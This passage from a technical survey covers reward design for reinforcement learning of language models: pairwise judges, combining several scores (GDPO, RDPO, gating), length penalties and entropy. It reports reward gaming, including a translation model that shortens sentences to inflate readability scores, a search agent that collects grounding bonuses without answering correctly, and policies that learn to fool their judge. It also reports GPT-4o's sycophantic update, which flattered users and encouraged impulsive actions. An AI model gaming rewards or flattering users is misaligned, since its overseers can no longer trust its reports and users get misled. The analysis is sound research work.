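The policy produced the shared response by always choosing the most probable token. The seeded knockout first compares every rollout with that response, then uses the results to keep strong rollouts from meeting early. It gave nearly the full benefit with half the comparisons. The researchers judged each pair in both orders, so each comparison took two calls.

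In the main experiment, the tournament-trained agent won 41.8% of the time, and the agent trained with GRPO on absolute scores won 16.4%. That gap may overstate the benefit of comparison, because the tournament judge also saw the agent's reasoning and tool use, while the judge that gave absolute scores saw only the final answer.

### Kimi K2's self-critique reward

Kimi K2, a large model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, supplied its own pairwise judge. According to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), the model first learned to judge from preference data. During reinforcement learning, the policy wrote several responses to each open-ended prompt, and the model acting as critic compared them in pairs against three kinds of rubric:

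- core rubrics, covering clarity, conversational fluency and an objective tone
- prescriptive rubrics against known tricks, such as opening with praise for the question or explaining why the response is good
- rubrics that human annotators wrote for particular kinds of request

Moonshot kept updating the critic during the run, using the policy's answers to prompts whose results a program could verify. It hoped that better judgment on those tasks would carry over to subjective ones. This is a sensible way to keep a model that judges its own answers tied to outside facts, but Kimi K2's benchmark results reflect all of its training, so they can't isolate the effect of these updates.

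The report acknowledges that the rubrics may favour confident answers even when the truth is uncertain, because they discourage phrases such as "I might be wrong" and reward a single decisive answer. A medical assistant trained this way could learn to name a single cause for a user's chest pain even when nobody could diagnose it from a message.

### The generation–verification gap

A model can usefully judge its own answers only if it recognizes good ones more reliably than it writes them. Motwani and colleagues call this difference the generation–verification gap:

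$$\text{gap}_N = \bar{V}^{(N)} - \bar{G}$$

Here $\bar{G}$ is the average quality of a single response, and $\bar{V}^{(N)}$ is the average quality of the response the model picks from *N* of its own. The model has a gap if $\bar{V}^{(N)}$ is greater than $\bar{G}$ for some *N*. Something other than the model must measure the quality.

The definition leads directly to a best-of-*N* test:

1. Sample *N* responses to each prompt from the model.
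2. Have the same model compare every pair and pick the response with the most wins.
3. Have an outside judge compare that response with ordinary single responses.

Motwani and colleagues ran the test on fiction, with GPT-5.2 as the outside judge. The chosen stories won more than half of their comparisons at every *N* from 2 upwards. The win rate rose with *N* and was higher for an 8-billion-parameter model than for a 4-billion-parameter one.

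For two responses, the gap equals the average difference in their quality multiplied by the judge's accuracy minus 50%, where accuracy gives more weight to pairs with larger differences. If the two typically differ by 0.2 and the judge picks the better one 70% of the time, the gap is 0.2 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 0.04. The gap is zero when the responses are equally good or the judge can't tell them apart, and negative when the judge tends to prefer the worse response. The paper proves that a small, idealized training step on win rates changes average quality in proportion to this gap. A designer should repeat the test during training, because the policy may learn to write answers that fool a judge that did well at the start.

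### Rubric Curriculum RL

Motwani and colleagues based a training method on this gap. The policy is Qwen3-4B, a small instruction-following model, and the judge is a frozen copy of it from before training. For each of 200 writing prompts, the policy writes eight stories, and the judge compares every pair on one criterion at a time.

Training begins with a single criterion, whether the story fulfils the prompt. The researchers add another every 100 steps until there are 13. The newest criterion carries half the weight, and the older ones share the other half equally. When the fourth is added at step 300, it counts for 1/2 and the other three for 1/6 each. The researchers chose the interval after training models on single criteria for 200 steps. Each model kept improving on its criterion, but the overall quality of its stories peaked around step 100 and then declined.

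The method needs neither human labels nor a stronger model, but it needs many comparisons. Eight stories make 28 pairs, so the judge makes at least 364 comparisons per prompt when all 13 criteria are active.

The main baseline was Gunjal and colleagues' method, which uses absolute scores and the whole rubric from the start. Other runs changed only the scoring or only the curriculum. On two fiction tests, FictionBench and Creative Writing v3, GPT-5.2 compared each trained model's stories with the original model's. The HealthBench columns give the improvement in score. Physicians validated the criteria in HealthBench's consensus subset.

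| Scoring | Criteria | FictionBench wins | Creative Writing v3 wins | HealthBench | HealthBench consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | All at once | 57.5% | 61.1% | +8.3% | +7.5% |
| Pairwise | All at once | 69.6% | 68.2% | | |
| Absolute | Added in turn | 55.7% | 61.4% | +13.4% | +23.9% |
| Pairwise | Added in turn | 73.9% | 69.3% | +14.6% | +25.4% |

In fiction, pairwise scoring produced most of the gain in win rates. The curriculum did not raise absolute scores on FictionBench and added about four points to pairwise scores. This gain is smaller than the spread among three further runs with the criteria in random orders, which had win rates of 73.9%, 79.6% and 81.0%.

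The curriculum helped keep the stories varied. With the full method, the policy's entropy ended at 93% of its starting value, compared with 73% for the baseline. With pairwise scoring alone, entropy fell to 83% within 300 steps. The full method also reduced repeated phrases, which became more common under the baseline.

The pattern reversed on HealthBench, where the curriculum brought most of the improvement and pairwise scoring added between one and two points. The researchers suggest this is because a judge can check a health criterion, such as whether an answer lists a treatment's side effects, without seeing another answer. The full method used 13 general criteria, yet it outperformed training on HealthBench's prompt-specific rubrics, slightly overall (+13.5%) and by a wide margin on the consensus subset (+10.5%).

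People also preferred the trained model's fiction. Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories without knowing which model wrote which, and they chose the trained model's story 70.5% of the time. Their agreement was moderate (a kappa of 0.55), and they showed no significant preference for longer stories. This is good evidence that the model improved, because the annotators had no part in the reward. But they compared the trained model only with the original, so the evidence that it beats the absolute-score baseline comes from judge models. GPT-5.2 preferred it to that baseline 71.4% of the time.

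Larger models gained more. The 14-billion-parameter model had a win rate of 75.2% against its own starting version, compared with 54.6% for the 0.6-billion-parameter model. This fits the idea that the method depends on the model's skill as a judge.

### Rewarding the best of a bad group

If all four rollouts tell the patient to take an antacid, one of them still ranks first. It may do so because it is polite, and GRPO will reinforce it with the same advantage of 1.16 that D received for good advice.

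Win rates within a group always average one half, so the average reward can't reveal the problem. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, show that GRPO strengthens the competition between rollouts. GRPO in effect compares each rollout's reward with the average reward of the other rollouts. A win raises the winner's reward and lowers that average, so the winner gains from both changes. If a designer adds a win rate to an absolute score and uses GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, the win rate gets 4/3 of its intended weight in a group of four. *Rubric Curriculum RL* demonstrates that a policy can improve while the average reward stays constant, but the designer needs another way to check whether it has improved.

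Absolute scores don't fully avoid the objection, since GRPO also reinforces the highest-scoring of four poor answers. But an absolute judge, unlike one that must pick winners, can give all four a zero, which leaves the policy unchanged.

The most direct fix is to add an absolute minimum standard. *Prioritizing the Best* ranks only responses that have passed a correctness check. *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth Solutions can Improve LLMs* (2026) gives invalid programs the lowest reward, and *From Absolute to Relative* (2026) trains its ranking model to place correct answers above incorrect ones. *Open Rubric System* (2026) adds a check for "red lines" on safety, instructions and facts to the pairwise judge's prompt.

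Placing bad answers below good ones doesn't help when every answer is bad. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* ranks failed attempts among themselves, so the best failure can still earn credit unless the designer turns off that ranking. For the chest-pain question, a stricter floor could give 0 to any answer that doesn't call for emergency care. Each answer that does would get 0.5 plus half its share of wins against the other passing answers. A and B would then get 0, C would get 0.5 and D would get 1, for advantages of −0.78, −0.78, 0.26 and 1.31. If all four answers recommended antacids instead of emergency care, they would all get 0 and none would be reinforced.

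Another option is to compare every rollout with an outside answer, such as one written by a physician, so that all four can lose. The designer would have to replace that answer as the policy improves, because once all four rollouts beat it, they tie again.

Some criteria don't need comparison. *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for research reports, scores each report singly on whether it responds to the request, and compares reports on reasoning and synthesis. It judges evidence both ways, with 106 single checks and 38 comparisons. The same division would suit the medical assistant, with single checks for urgency and the safety of its advice on medicines, and comparisons for clarity and tone.

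## Combining several scores into one training signal

A designer who scores safety with single checks and tone with comparisons has several scores for each rollout, but GRPO needs a single number. The usual solution is a weighted sum, which multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. This is easy to implement, but the weights often don't have the effect the designer intended.

### How a weighted sum changes its own weights

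Suppose the designer gives safety a weight of 0.7 and tone a weight of 0.3. Late in training, all four answers to the chest-pain question now tell the patient to call an ambulance. Answers J and K also warn the patient not to drive, so they score slightly higher on safety. L and M omit the warning but sound warmer.

| Rollout | Safety | Tone | Weighted sum | GRPO advantage | Advantage if each score is normalized first |
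|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.69 | −1.22 | 0.26 |
| K | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.11 | 0.49 |
| L | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.74 | −0.11 | −0.49 |
| M | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 1.22 | −0.26 |

GRPO reinforces M most and discourages J most, although safety has more than twice the weight of tone. This happens because the tone scores vary more, with a standard deviation of 0.26 compared with 0.058 for safety.

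Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization*, give a short proof for a plain sum, which extends easily to a weighted one. Write each score as its group mean μ plus its standard deviation σ times a standardized score *z*:

$$\sum_k w_k r_k = \sum_k w_k \mu_k + \sum_k w_k \sigma_k z_k$$

The first term on the right is the same for every rollout, so it disappears when GRPO subtracts the group's average. In the second term, each standardized score has an effective weight of *w*σ. This is 0.7 × 0.058 = 0.040 for safety and 0.3 × 0.26 = 0.077 for tone, so safety has 34% of the total weight instead of 70%. This share also changes from prompt to prompt, because each group has its own standard deviations.

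*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) expresses the same effect as a correlation between each score and GRPO's advantage. If two uncorrelated scores have standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations under its formula are 0.20 for the first and 0.98 for the second.

Researchers trained three small models to translate English into readable Japanese, using a reward that added an accuracy score to a readability score. The readability score varied more, and under GRPO one of the models, Llama-3.2-3B, learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese. In one example it shortened the English sentence instead of translating it, which earned a readability score of 0.99. GPT-4o-mini, which was not used in the reward, preferred this model's translations to those of its untrained version only 35.6% of the time. When the researchers normalized each score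 before adding them, the figure was 68.8%. Normalizing also raised the figures for the other two models, from 66.0% to 76.8% and from 53.0% to 88.8%.

### Normalizing each score separately

At the chip company NVIDIA, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, use the same separate normalization with weights and one further step. For rollout *j*, the combined advantage is

$$A_j = \sum_k w_k \, \frac{r_{k,j} - \text{mean}(r_k)}{\text{std}(r_k)}$$

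where the mean and standard deviation come from the rollout's own group. GDPO then normalizes these sums across the whole training batch, so that adding more scores doesn't make the updates larger. Training sometimes failed to converge without this last step. The final column of the table above uses the formula before batch normalization. J and K, the two answers with the warning, now have positive advantages.

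Liu and colleagues give an example with two binary rewards and two sampled answers. Suppose one reward is for saying to call an ambulance and the other is for naming the warning signs. If the first answer earns neither reward and the second earns one, the totals are 0 and 1. GRPO subtracts the mean of 0.5 and divides by the standard deviation of 0.71, which gives advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. If the second answer earns both rewards, the totals are 0 and 2, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.41, so the advantages are still −0.71 and 0.71.

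With separate normalization, each rule on which the two answers differ adds −0.71 to the worse answer's total and 0.71 to the better one's, and a rule on which they agree adds nothing. The first pair, which differs on one rule, still gets −0.71 and 0.71, but the second, which differs on two, gets −1.41 and 1.41. An answer that is better on two rules therefore produces a stronger update than an answer that is better on one.

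Separate normalization doesn't break every tie. If three answers each satisfy exactly one rule, two of them the first rule and one the second, GDPO with equal weights gives all three an advantage of zero. The first rule contributes 0.58, 0.58 and −1.15, the second contributes −0.58, −0.58 and 1.15, and the sums are all zero. Liu and colleagues also describe this case, but they state that the advantages are nonzero.

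The researchers compared the two methods on tool calling, mathematics and code. In tool calling, they rewarded correct calls and correct format. In mathematics, they rewarded correct answers and staying under 4,000 tokens. In code, the rewards were based on tests passed, length and whether the program ran without crashing. The table shows selected results, with AIME as the benchmark for mathematics and CodeContests for code.

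| Task and size of model | Measure | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling, 1.5B | Accuracy | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| | Correct format | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| Mathematics, 1.5B | Accuracy | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| | Over the length limit | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| Mathematics, 7B | Accuracy | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| | Over the length limit | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Code, 7B | Tests passed | 65.6% | 65.6% |
| | Over the length limit | 19.3% | 15.8% |
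| | Programs that crash or don't compile | 3.9% | 2.5% |

The tool-calling figures are the most reliable because they are averages over five runs. In mathematics, both methods left AIME accuracy below that of the untrained models (29.8% and 55.4%), so GDPO reduced the accuracy lost to the length limit but did not eliminate the loss.

Liu and colleagues also tried removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation. This change too gives the two pairs of answers in the example different advantages, but the resulting model never produced the correct format in tool calling.

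Independent results are more mixed. In *Two is better than one* (2026), a small model trained on two rewards held its peak accuracy when the rewards were normalized separately, but peaked early and then declined when they were added before normalization. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, found little difference between the two methods on coding tasks with seven rewards. Average scores over four benchmarks were within 0.2 points of each other for models of 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, though GDPO led by 1.6 points at 7 billion.

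Hu and colleagues got better results at every size with a different change, which beat GRPO by 0.8 to 4.2 points. They keep the weighted sum but divide it by the square root of the sum of all the entries in the scores' correlation matrix. With two perfectly correlated scores the divisor is 2, and with two uncorrelated ones it is 1.41, so groups in which the scores agree get smaller updates. The division doesn't change the order of answers within a group, though, so M would still come first in the chest-pain example.

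A program computed most of the scores in these experiments. The closest test on hard-to-verify qualities is *BalCapRLa* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Apple on training models to describe images. Judge models scored each caption for correctness, coverage and language quality. The researchers report that normalizing the scores separately worked better than ordinary GRPO. Their 3-billion-parameter model improved on all three main benchmarks. An earlier model, CapRL, gained more on the benchmark that measures whether a caption helps answer questions about the image, but its score fell on the one that compares captions by preference. Its captions were also three times as long as the untrained model's.

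### Skewed and overlapping scores

Separate normalization can amplify noise. If the tone scores in a group differ only because the judge is inconsistent, dividing them by their small standard deviation gives this noise as much influence as a real difference in safety. A weighted sum without this step would give the noise almost no influence.

A rare failure can also dominate a group. If one of sixteen rollouts breaks a format rule, its normalized score is −3.75 and the other fifteen each get 0.25. That one rollout accounts for half the sum of the group's absolute advantages on that score. Adding two scores that measure nearly the same quality also counts that quality twice.

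Bai and colleagues, at the Chinese company Meituan, designed Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization (RDPO) to deal with the last two problems. It replaces the usual normalization of each score with a quantile method:

1. Sort the group's scores and measure the gap between each pair of neighbours, relative to the typical spread of that score across the batch.
2. Add one to each gap and take the logarithm, which compresses large gaps. Gaps of 4 and 1 become 1.61 and 0.69, so the first is now 2.3 times the second instead of four times.
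3. Place the rollouts along a line from 0 to 1, spaced in proportion to the compressed gaps.
4. Treat each position as a percentile of the standard normal distribution and use the corresponding value as the normalized score. The midpoint becomes 0, and a position of 0.84 becomes about 1.

In Meituan's measurements, this reduced the largest rollout's share of the update on all four kinds of task in the training mixture.

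The next step, whitening, corrects for overlap between scores. RDPO keeps a running estimate of the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each normalized score varies and how the scores vary together. It then transforms each rollout's vector of scores **A** into

$$\mathbf{W} = \Sigma^{-1/2}\mathbf{A}$$

and adds up the components of **W**. If the estimate is accurate, the transformed scores are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

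Meituan's writing tasks had three scores: a rubric, a reward model and length. Suppose each has a variance of 1, the first two have a correlation of 0.8, and neither is correlated with length. In a plain sum, the rubric and the reward model together account for 3.6 of the 4.6 units of variance, or 78%. Whitening multiplies each of them by 1/√1.8, or 0.75, and leaves length unchanged, which reduces their share to 67%. With only two scores of equal variance, whitening multiplies both by the same number, so the order of the rollouts doesn't change. Meituan's mathematics, code and instruction-following tasks each had two scores, so whitening probably mattered there mainly for the balance between tasks.

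Meituan used RDPO to train its large model LongCat-Flash and compared the result with ordinary GRPO.

| Benchmark | Before reinforcement learning | GRPO | RDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| WritingBench | 83.2% | 84.1% | 87.6% |
| ArenaHard, creative writing | 70.6% | 82.5% | 89.0% |
| ArenaHard, hard prompts | 49.4% | 65.8% | 76.1% |
| IFEval, following instructions | 86.1% | 89.5% | 90.4% |
| GPQA, science questions | 66.4% | 68.5% | 67.8% |
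| HumanEval+, code | 92.7% | 89.0% | 91.5% |

The gains in writing and on hard prompts are large. But nobody trained LongCat-Flash with GDPO, so simply normalizing each score separately might have produced much of the improvement.

Bai and colleagues compared RDPO with GDPO on a smaller model. RDPO raised the IFEval score from 78.6 to 83.6 and did slightly better on hard prompts. But the small model got worse at creative writing with every method, falling from 30.1 before training to 26.1 with GRPO, 24.0 with GDPO and 21.5 with RDPO. Adding either the quantile method or whitening to GDPO improved its creative-writing score, but adding both lowered it. Bai and colleagues don't explain this, or why the large model's creative writing improved so much.

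### Paying for one quality only when another is present

Normalization gives the scores similar influence, but some are still easier to raise than others. In Liu and colleagues' mathematics runs, the policy earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while its accuracy dropped. Reducing the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 had little effect.

Gating the length reward, so that the policy received it only if its answer was also correct, worked better. With GDPO, gating raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, above its accuracy before training. It also raised the share of answers over the length limit from 0.2% to 12.3%, still far below the 85.6% before training. With the gate in place, changing the weight on the length reward had a steady, predictable effect.

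A gate can also work inside a rubric. Bai and colleagues set the whole rubric reward to zero if a response fails any criterion marked as essential. In the earlier example of answers E to H, F gave a wrong dose but still had an advantage of 0.49, because its good features outweighed the error. If avoiding a wrong dose is essential, F and H both score 0, while E and G keep their 0.7 and 0.5. F's advantage becomes −0.84. The drawback is that F now ties with H, although F is much better in other respects.

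Bai and colleagues apply a softer rule to their reward model, capping its score at the rubric score when the rubric score is below 0.5. An answer that scores 0.3 on the rubric and 0.9 with the reward model therefore counts as 0.3 on both. The reward still jumps at the threshold, because raising the rubric score from 0.49 to 0.50 restores the full 0.9. Near that point, one mistaken verdict from the judge can change the reward a lot.

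Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes what can happen without a gate. Verma trained a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. The reward was a weighted sum of five terms:

- the word overlap (F1) between the answer and the correct answer
- a bonus for grounding, meaning that the answer's words appear in the retrieved passages
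- a penalty for the number of searches
- a penalty for repeated searches
- a penalty for malformed tool calls

The policy improved early in training. By step 1,000, the training score was about 0.50 and the grounding measure had reached about 88%, but accuracy on separate test questions had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9%. The policy could collect the grounding bonus and avoid the penalties without answering correctly. Around step 1,300, its responses grew until they hit the length limit, and the run collapsed. Verma doubled the limit, and the run collapsed again about 100 steps later.

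Verma's solution was to multiply the four extra terms by a gate that depends on F1:

$$R = F_1 + F_1\,\sigma(F_1)\,(\text{bonus} - \text{penalties})$$

Here σ is the same S-shaped function as in the Bradley–Terry formula. The gate is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 when F1 is 0.5, and 0.73 for a perfect answer. Verma prefers this smooth gate to an on–off switch partly because it keeps the reward differentiable. That reason doesn't hold, because GRPO never differentiates the reward, but the gate does give partly correct answers some credit for good behaviour.

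Verma's later runs without the gate didn't collapse, but they did worse. It's hard to say how much worse, because two evaluations of the same gated model, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave average accuracies of 30.8% and 23.1%, and Verma hasn't found out why. The extra reward terms were still useful. With F1 as the only reward, the policy searched far too often and the run collapsed at about step 600.

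Gates have two weaknesses that matter for a medical assistant. If almost every answer fails the main test, the gate removes the other scores too, and the policy has little to learn from. Verma therefore recommends teaching the policy from examples first, or giving partial credit. This gate also switches off penalties, so a wrong answer gets the same reward whether or not the policy wasted searches. A penalty for dangerous advice should stay outside the gate, because dangerous advice makes a wrong answer worse.

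### A case where separate normalization failed

Verma also tried four versions of normalizing the five terms separately, and none beat the gated sum. The first used the five terms directly and failed. The second, with terms for search strategy, was unstable. The third added a gate and ran out of memory at about step 213 without having learned anything, and the fourth had learned nothing by about step 250. Verma calls the method GDPO and distinguishes it from NVIDIA's, but the core operation in both is to standardize each score within its group and then combine the results.

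Verma attributes this to correlation between the terms, which made their updates partly cancel out. But correlation alone can't be the reason, because GDPO still matched GRPO on Hu and colleagues' coding rewards, which were strongly linked: a program must compile before it can run and run before it can pass its tests. Updates cancel when a bonus and a penalty rise together, as they did for Verma's search agent. A policy that searches more tends to find better evidence but also incurs a larger penalty for its searches.

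Another difference is that Liu and colleagues combined two or three scores, all central to the task, while Verma combined one central score with four minor ones. Under Ichihara and colleagues' formula, when uncorrelated scores are normalized separately and weighted equally, each has a correlation of 0.71 with the advantage if there are two scores, but only 0.45 if there are five. A small penalty for extra searches could then have as much influence as a correct answer unless the designer set its weight very low. The gate had also already dealt with the problem that separate normalization was meant to solve.

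These four runs are weak evidence against separate normalization in general, because each setup was run only once, several things changed between runs, and one run ran out of memory. They do suggest normalizing scores separately only when those scores should have similar influence. For the medical assistant, that might mean separately normalizing the explanation and tone scores but leaving a small penalty for bad formatting on its original scale.

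### When one quality improves at another's expense

In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, Lu and Jiang (2026) tested whether a better way of combining scores could prevent such failures. They call it *cross-objective interference* when one quality falls well below its peak during training while another improves. They tried nine established methods and one of their own on three small models, rewarding accuracy, clarity and conciseness on mathematics problems. The nine included fixed weights, several kinds of changing weights, and methods that combine the gradients of separate objectives, but not GDPO.

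Interference occurred in 19 of the 30 runs, and accuracy was always the quality that declined. Eighteen of the 19 cases came from two Qwen2.5 models, while on Qwen3-1.7B only the fixed weighted sum caused interference. Repeating the runs with GRPO instead of a simpler algorithm gave much the same pattern.

To check whether accuracy would have fallen anyway, the researchers trained one of the Qwen2.5 models on accuracy alone. It finished at 53.5% accuracy, compared with 35.9% when trained on a weighted sum of all three rewards.

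The same thing happened in summarization, where quality is harder to verify. Summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about four, which left little room for false statements. Their faithfulness score rose, but their coverage of the source fell from 0.241 to 0.054.

Lu and Jiang's theory predicts which qualities are at risk. For a small update of size η, the change in the average of score *m* is approximately

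$$\Delta r_m \approx \eta\,\text{Cov}(r_m, s), \qquad \text{Cov}(r_m, s) = \sum_j w_j\,\text{Cov}(r_m, r_j)$$

where *s* is the weighted sum and the covariance is averaged over prompts. Covariance is positive when two quantities tend to rise together and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises. In the example of answers J to M, safety has a variance of 0.0033 and a covariance of −0.0133 with tone. Its covariance with the weighted sum is 0.7 × 0.0033 − 0.3 × 0.0133, or about −0.0017. An update on this group would therefore make the answers less safe. A designer can calculate this from scores that the training run already produces.

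The sign of the covariance is a useful warning, but it misses some failures. In a test of instruction following, helpfulness had a negative covariance with the total on about 42% of prompts and ended slightly below its starting value. But accuracy in the mathematics runs and coverage in the summaries both fell from their peaks even though their covariances were almost never negative. These declines built up over many steps, and the formula describes only one small step.

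Lu and Jiang's method, COVER, raises the weight of a score whenever its covariance with the update falls below a target. With the highest target they tried, final accuracy on the mathematics problems rose from 35.8% to 43.5%, and the drop from peak accuracy shrank from 14.9 to 10.1 points, but the conciseness score fell from 0.959 to 0.859. At that target, COVER raised the weight on accuracy at every step until it made up 74% of the total, so a fixed schedule that steadily increased the weight might have done as well. COVER also did not stop the collapse in summarization. Other methods adjust weights for a different purpose, to keep a metric within a set limit.

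### OpenAI's sycophantic update

A new reward can also weaken an old one in a product that millions of people use. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a leading ChatGPT model, that the company finished releasing on April 25, 2025. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

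OpenAI trains its models with a weighted set of reward signals, which cover qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy under control. The ratings probably added to the sycophancy, because people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

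Before the update's release, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new model. But such trials rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so they shared a weakness with the new reward. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it because of the positive results from users. OpenAI's release process had no evaluation for sycophancy.

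By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong with the model. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began a rollback to the previous version, which took about a day to complete. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI calls its diagnosis an early assessment and gives no weights, so outsiders can't tell how much the new signal contributed compared with the other changes. But adding a reward can weaken the influence of an existing one even if the existing weights stay the same. Adding a second, uncorrelated score with the same effective weight to a single score lowers the first score's correlation with the advantage from 1 to 0.71. If the two scores have a correlation of −0.5, it falls to 0.5.

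Before adding a signal, a designer can score a sample of rollouts and check how strongly each existing score correlates with the total, both with and without the new signal. A drop in correlation would show, before training begins, that a score loses influence. This check works only for qualities that already have a score, so OpenAI would have needed a measure of sycophancy to see it getting worse.

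## Controlling one training metric: length, entropy or distance from the starting model

A policy's reward can rise while its answers grow very long, become nearly identical, or drift far from those of the starting model. Developers can control each of these problems separately. Most of the evidence about these controls comes from mathematics problems, so it shows how much a control reduces accuracy but gives little information about whether it makes explanations less clear.

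### Why answers grow or shrink

Answers often grow longer because extra content earns more reward, whether through longer reasoning in mathematics or by satisfying another item on a rubric. How the training program averages the update can add to this growth. GRPO's usual objective divides each rollout's contribution by its number of tokens. If two wrong answers both have an advantage of −1, each token gets −0.01 in a 100-token answer but only −0.001 in a 1,000-token one. Training therefore discourages each token less when a wrong answer is long.

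The alternative is to average over all the tokens in the batch, which gives every token the same weight. Verma blames this method for making answers longer, because long answers then have more total influence, and recommends the first method. The arithmetic above suggests that the first method can also make answers longer, so a designer whose model's answers are growing should try both.

Training can also make answers shorter. Sanders, Weir and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems using rewards from a judge model. The judge marked an answer wrong if it found any mistake from a list of known reasoning errors. The answers became much shorter, perhaps because a short answer has fewer places where the judge could find a mistake.

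The researchers then penalized outputs shorter than 200 (the paper doesn't specify the unit) by (200 − length)/200, so an output of length 50 lost 0.75. The best validation accuracy rose from 15.2% to 19.9%, or about 16 more correct answers on 340 problems. A model trained with an answer checker reached 16.1%. These figures come from the best checkpoint of each run, so the real benefit may be smaller.

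### Fixed length penalties

The simplest way to shorten answers is to subtract a penalty with a fixed weight from the reward of every answer over a token budget, but the weight is hard to choose. *LACONIC* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares three fixed weights with its own method, which adjusts the weight during training, on a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with a budget of 1,000 tokens. The table gives averages over four mathematics benchmarks.

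| Length penalty | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 51.1% | 5,176 |
| None | 48.4% | 3,484 |
| Fixed weight of 0.001 | 46.8% | 3,396 |
| Fixed weight of 0.01 | 45.6% | 2,897 |
| Fixed weight of 0.05 | 41.5% | 1,528 |
| Adaptive weight | 47.1% | 1,643 |

Answers got shorter even without a length penalty, probably because training cut them off at about 4,000 tokens. The smallest penalty weight barely shortened them further, and the largest lowered accuracy by almost seven points compared with no penalty. A designer would have to repeat this search for a weight with each new model and task.

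### LACONIC's adaptive penalty

LACONIC replaces the fixed weight with a multiplier, λ, which rises while the average answer is over budget and falls while it is under. For a rollout of length *L* with task reward *r* and a budget of *B* tokens, the reward becomes

$$r - \lambda \max\left(\frac{L-B}{B},\, 0\right)$$

After each batch with average length $\bar{L}$, the multiplier changes by a step of size η and stays between 0 and a ceiling Λ:

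$$\lambda_{\text{new}} = \min\left\{\Lambda,\ \max\left\{0,\ \lambda + \eta\,\frac{\bar{L}-B}{B}\right\}\right\}$$

Suppose the medical assistant has a budget of 200 tokens, λ is 0.10 and η is 0.01. A 300-token answer is 50% over budget, so it loses 0.05. If the batch averages 260 tokens, λ rises to 0.103. If the next batch averages 180, λ falls to 0.102. Once λ reaches zero, training is ordinary GRPO until the average goes over budget again.

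The penalty has to stay at zero for answers shorter than the budget. When the researchers let it go negative, so that very short answers earned a bonus, one small model's answers shrank to under 10 tokens and its training accuracy fell from 40% to 8% before it recovered.

Liu and colleagues set the ceiling at *B*/(*L*_max − *B*), where *L*_max is the maximum length, so that a correct answer never scores below a wrong one for being long. With a budget of 1,000 tokens and a maximum of 4,000, the ceiling is 1/3. This protection assumes answers score either 0 or 1. With a judge's graded scores, a safe answer that earns 0.8 but runs to twice the budget would drop to 0.47, below a short answer that earns 0.5.

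GRPO can also give a small length penalty a large effect. Suppose four answers all score 0.8 and have 200, 250, 300 and 350 tokens. Their rewards then differ only by the length penalty, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the penalty's weight, λ. The advantages are 1.16, 0.39, −0.39 and −1.16 whether λ is 0.001 or 0.1. The size of λ matters only in groups where the task scores differ.

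In LACONIC's main test, with a budget of 2,000 tokens, the model's accuracy was 50.3%, 0.8 points lower than before training, and its answers were 52% shorter. The best competing method, ThinkPrune, reached 49.7% with somewhat longer answers. LACONIC's accuracy changed more on some individual benchmarks, falling by four points on AIME 2024, which has the longest answers, and rising by four on Minerva. On Qwen3-8B, LACONIC cut length by 46% compared with ordinary GRPO but lowered accuracy from 55.0% to 52.2%.

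A tenfold change in η moved accuracy by less than a point, so LACONIC removes most of the tuning. The designer still has to choose the budget, and reducing it from 2,000 tokens to 1,000 lowered accuracy by 3.2 points. The paper proves that, under idealized conditions, the policy's accuracy is at most *B*/*L*_max below the best possible within the budget. For the main test, this bound allows a loss of about 50 points, so the experiments are much better evidence than the theorem.

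Because the budget applies to the average length, short answers to easy questions leave room for long answers to hard ones. But LACONIC cannot set a different budget for each kind of question. A medical assistant might need one budget for emergencies and another for explaining a chronic illness.

### How entropy falls

At one position in a response, the policy's entropy is

$$H = -\sum_x p(x)\ln p(x)$$

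where *p*(*x*) is the probability of token *x*. Suppose the policy has written "You should" and gives "call" a probability of 0.7, "see" 0.2 and "take" 0.1. The three terms are 0.25, 0.32 and 0.23, so the entropy is 0.80. If training raises "call" to 0.9 and lowers the others to 0.07 and 0.03, the entropy falls to 0.39.

Entropy tends to fall because the policy mostly samples tokens it already considers likely, and reinforcing them makes it more certain. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective*, work out the effect of each kind of update:

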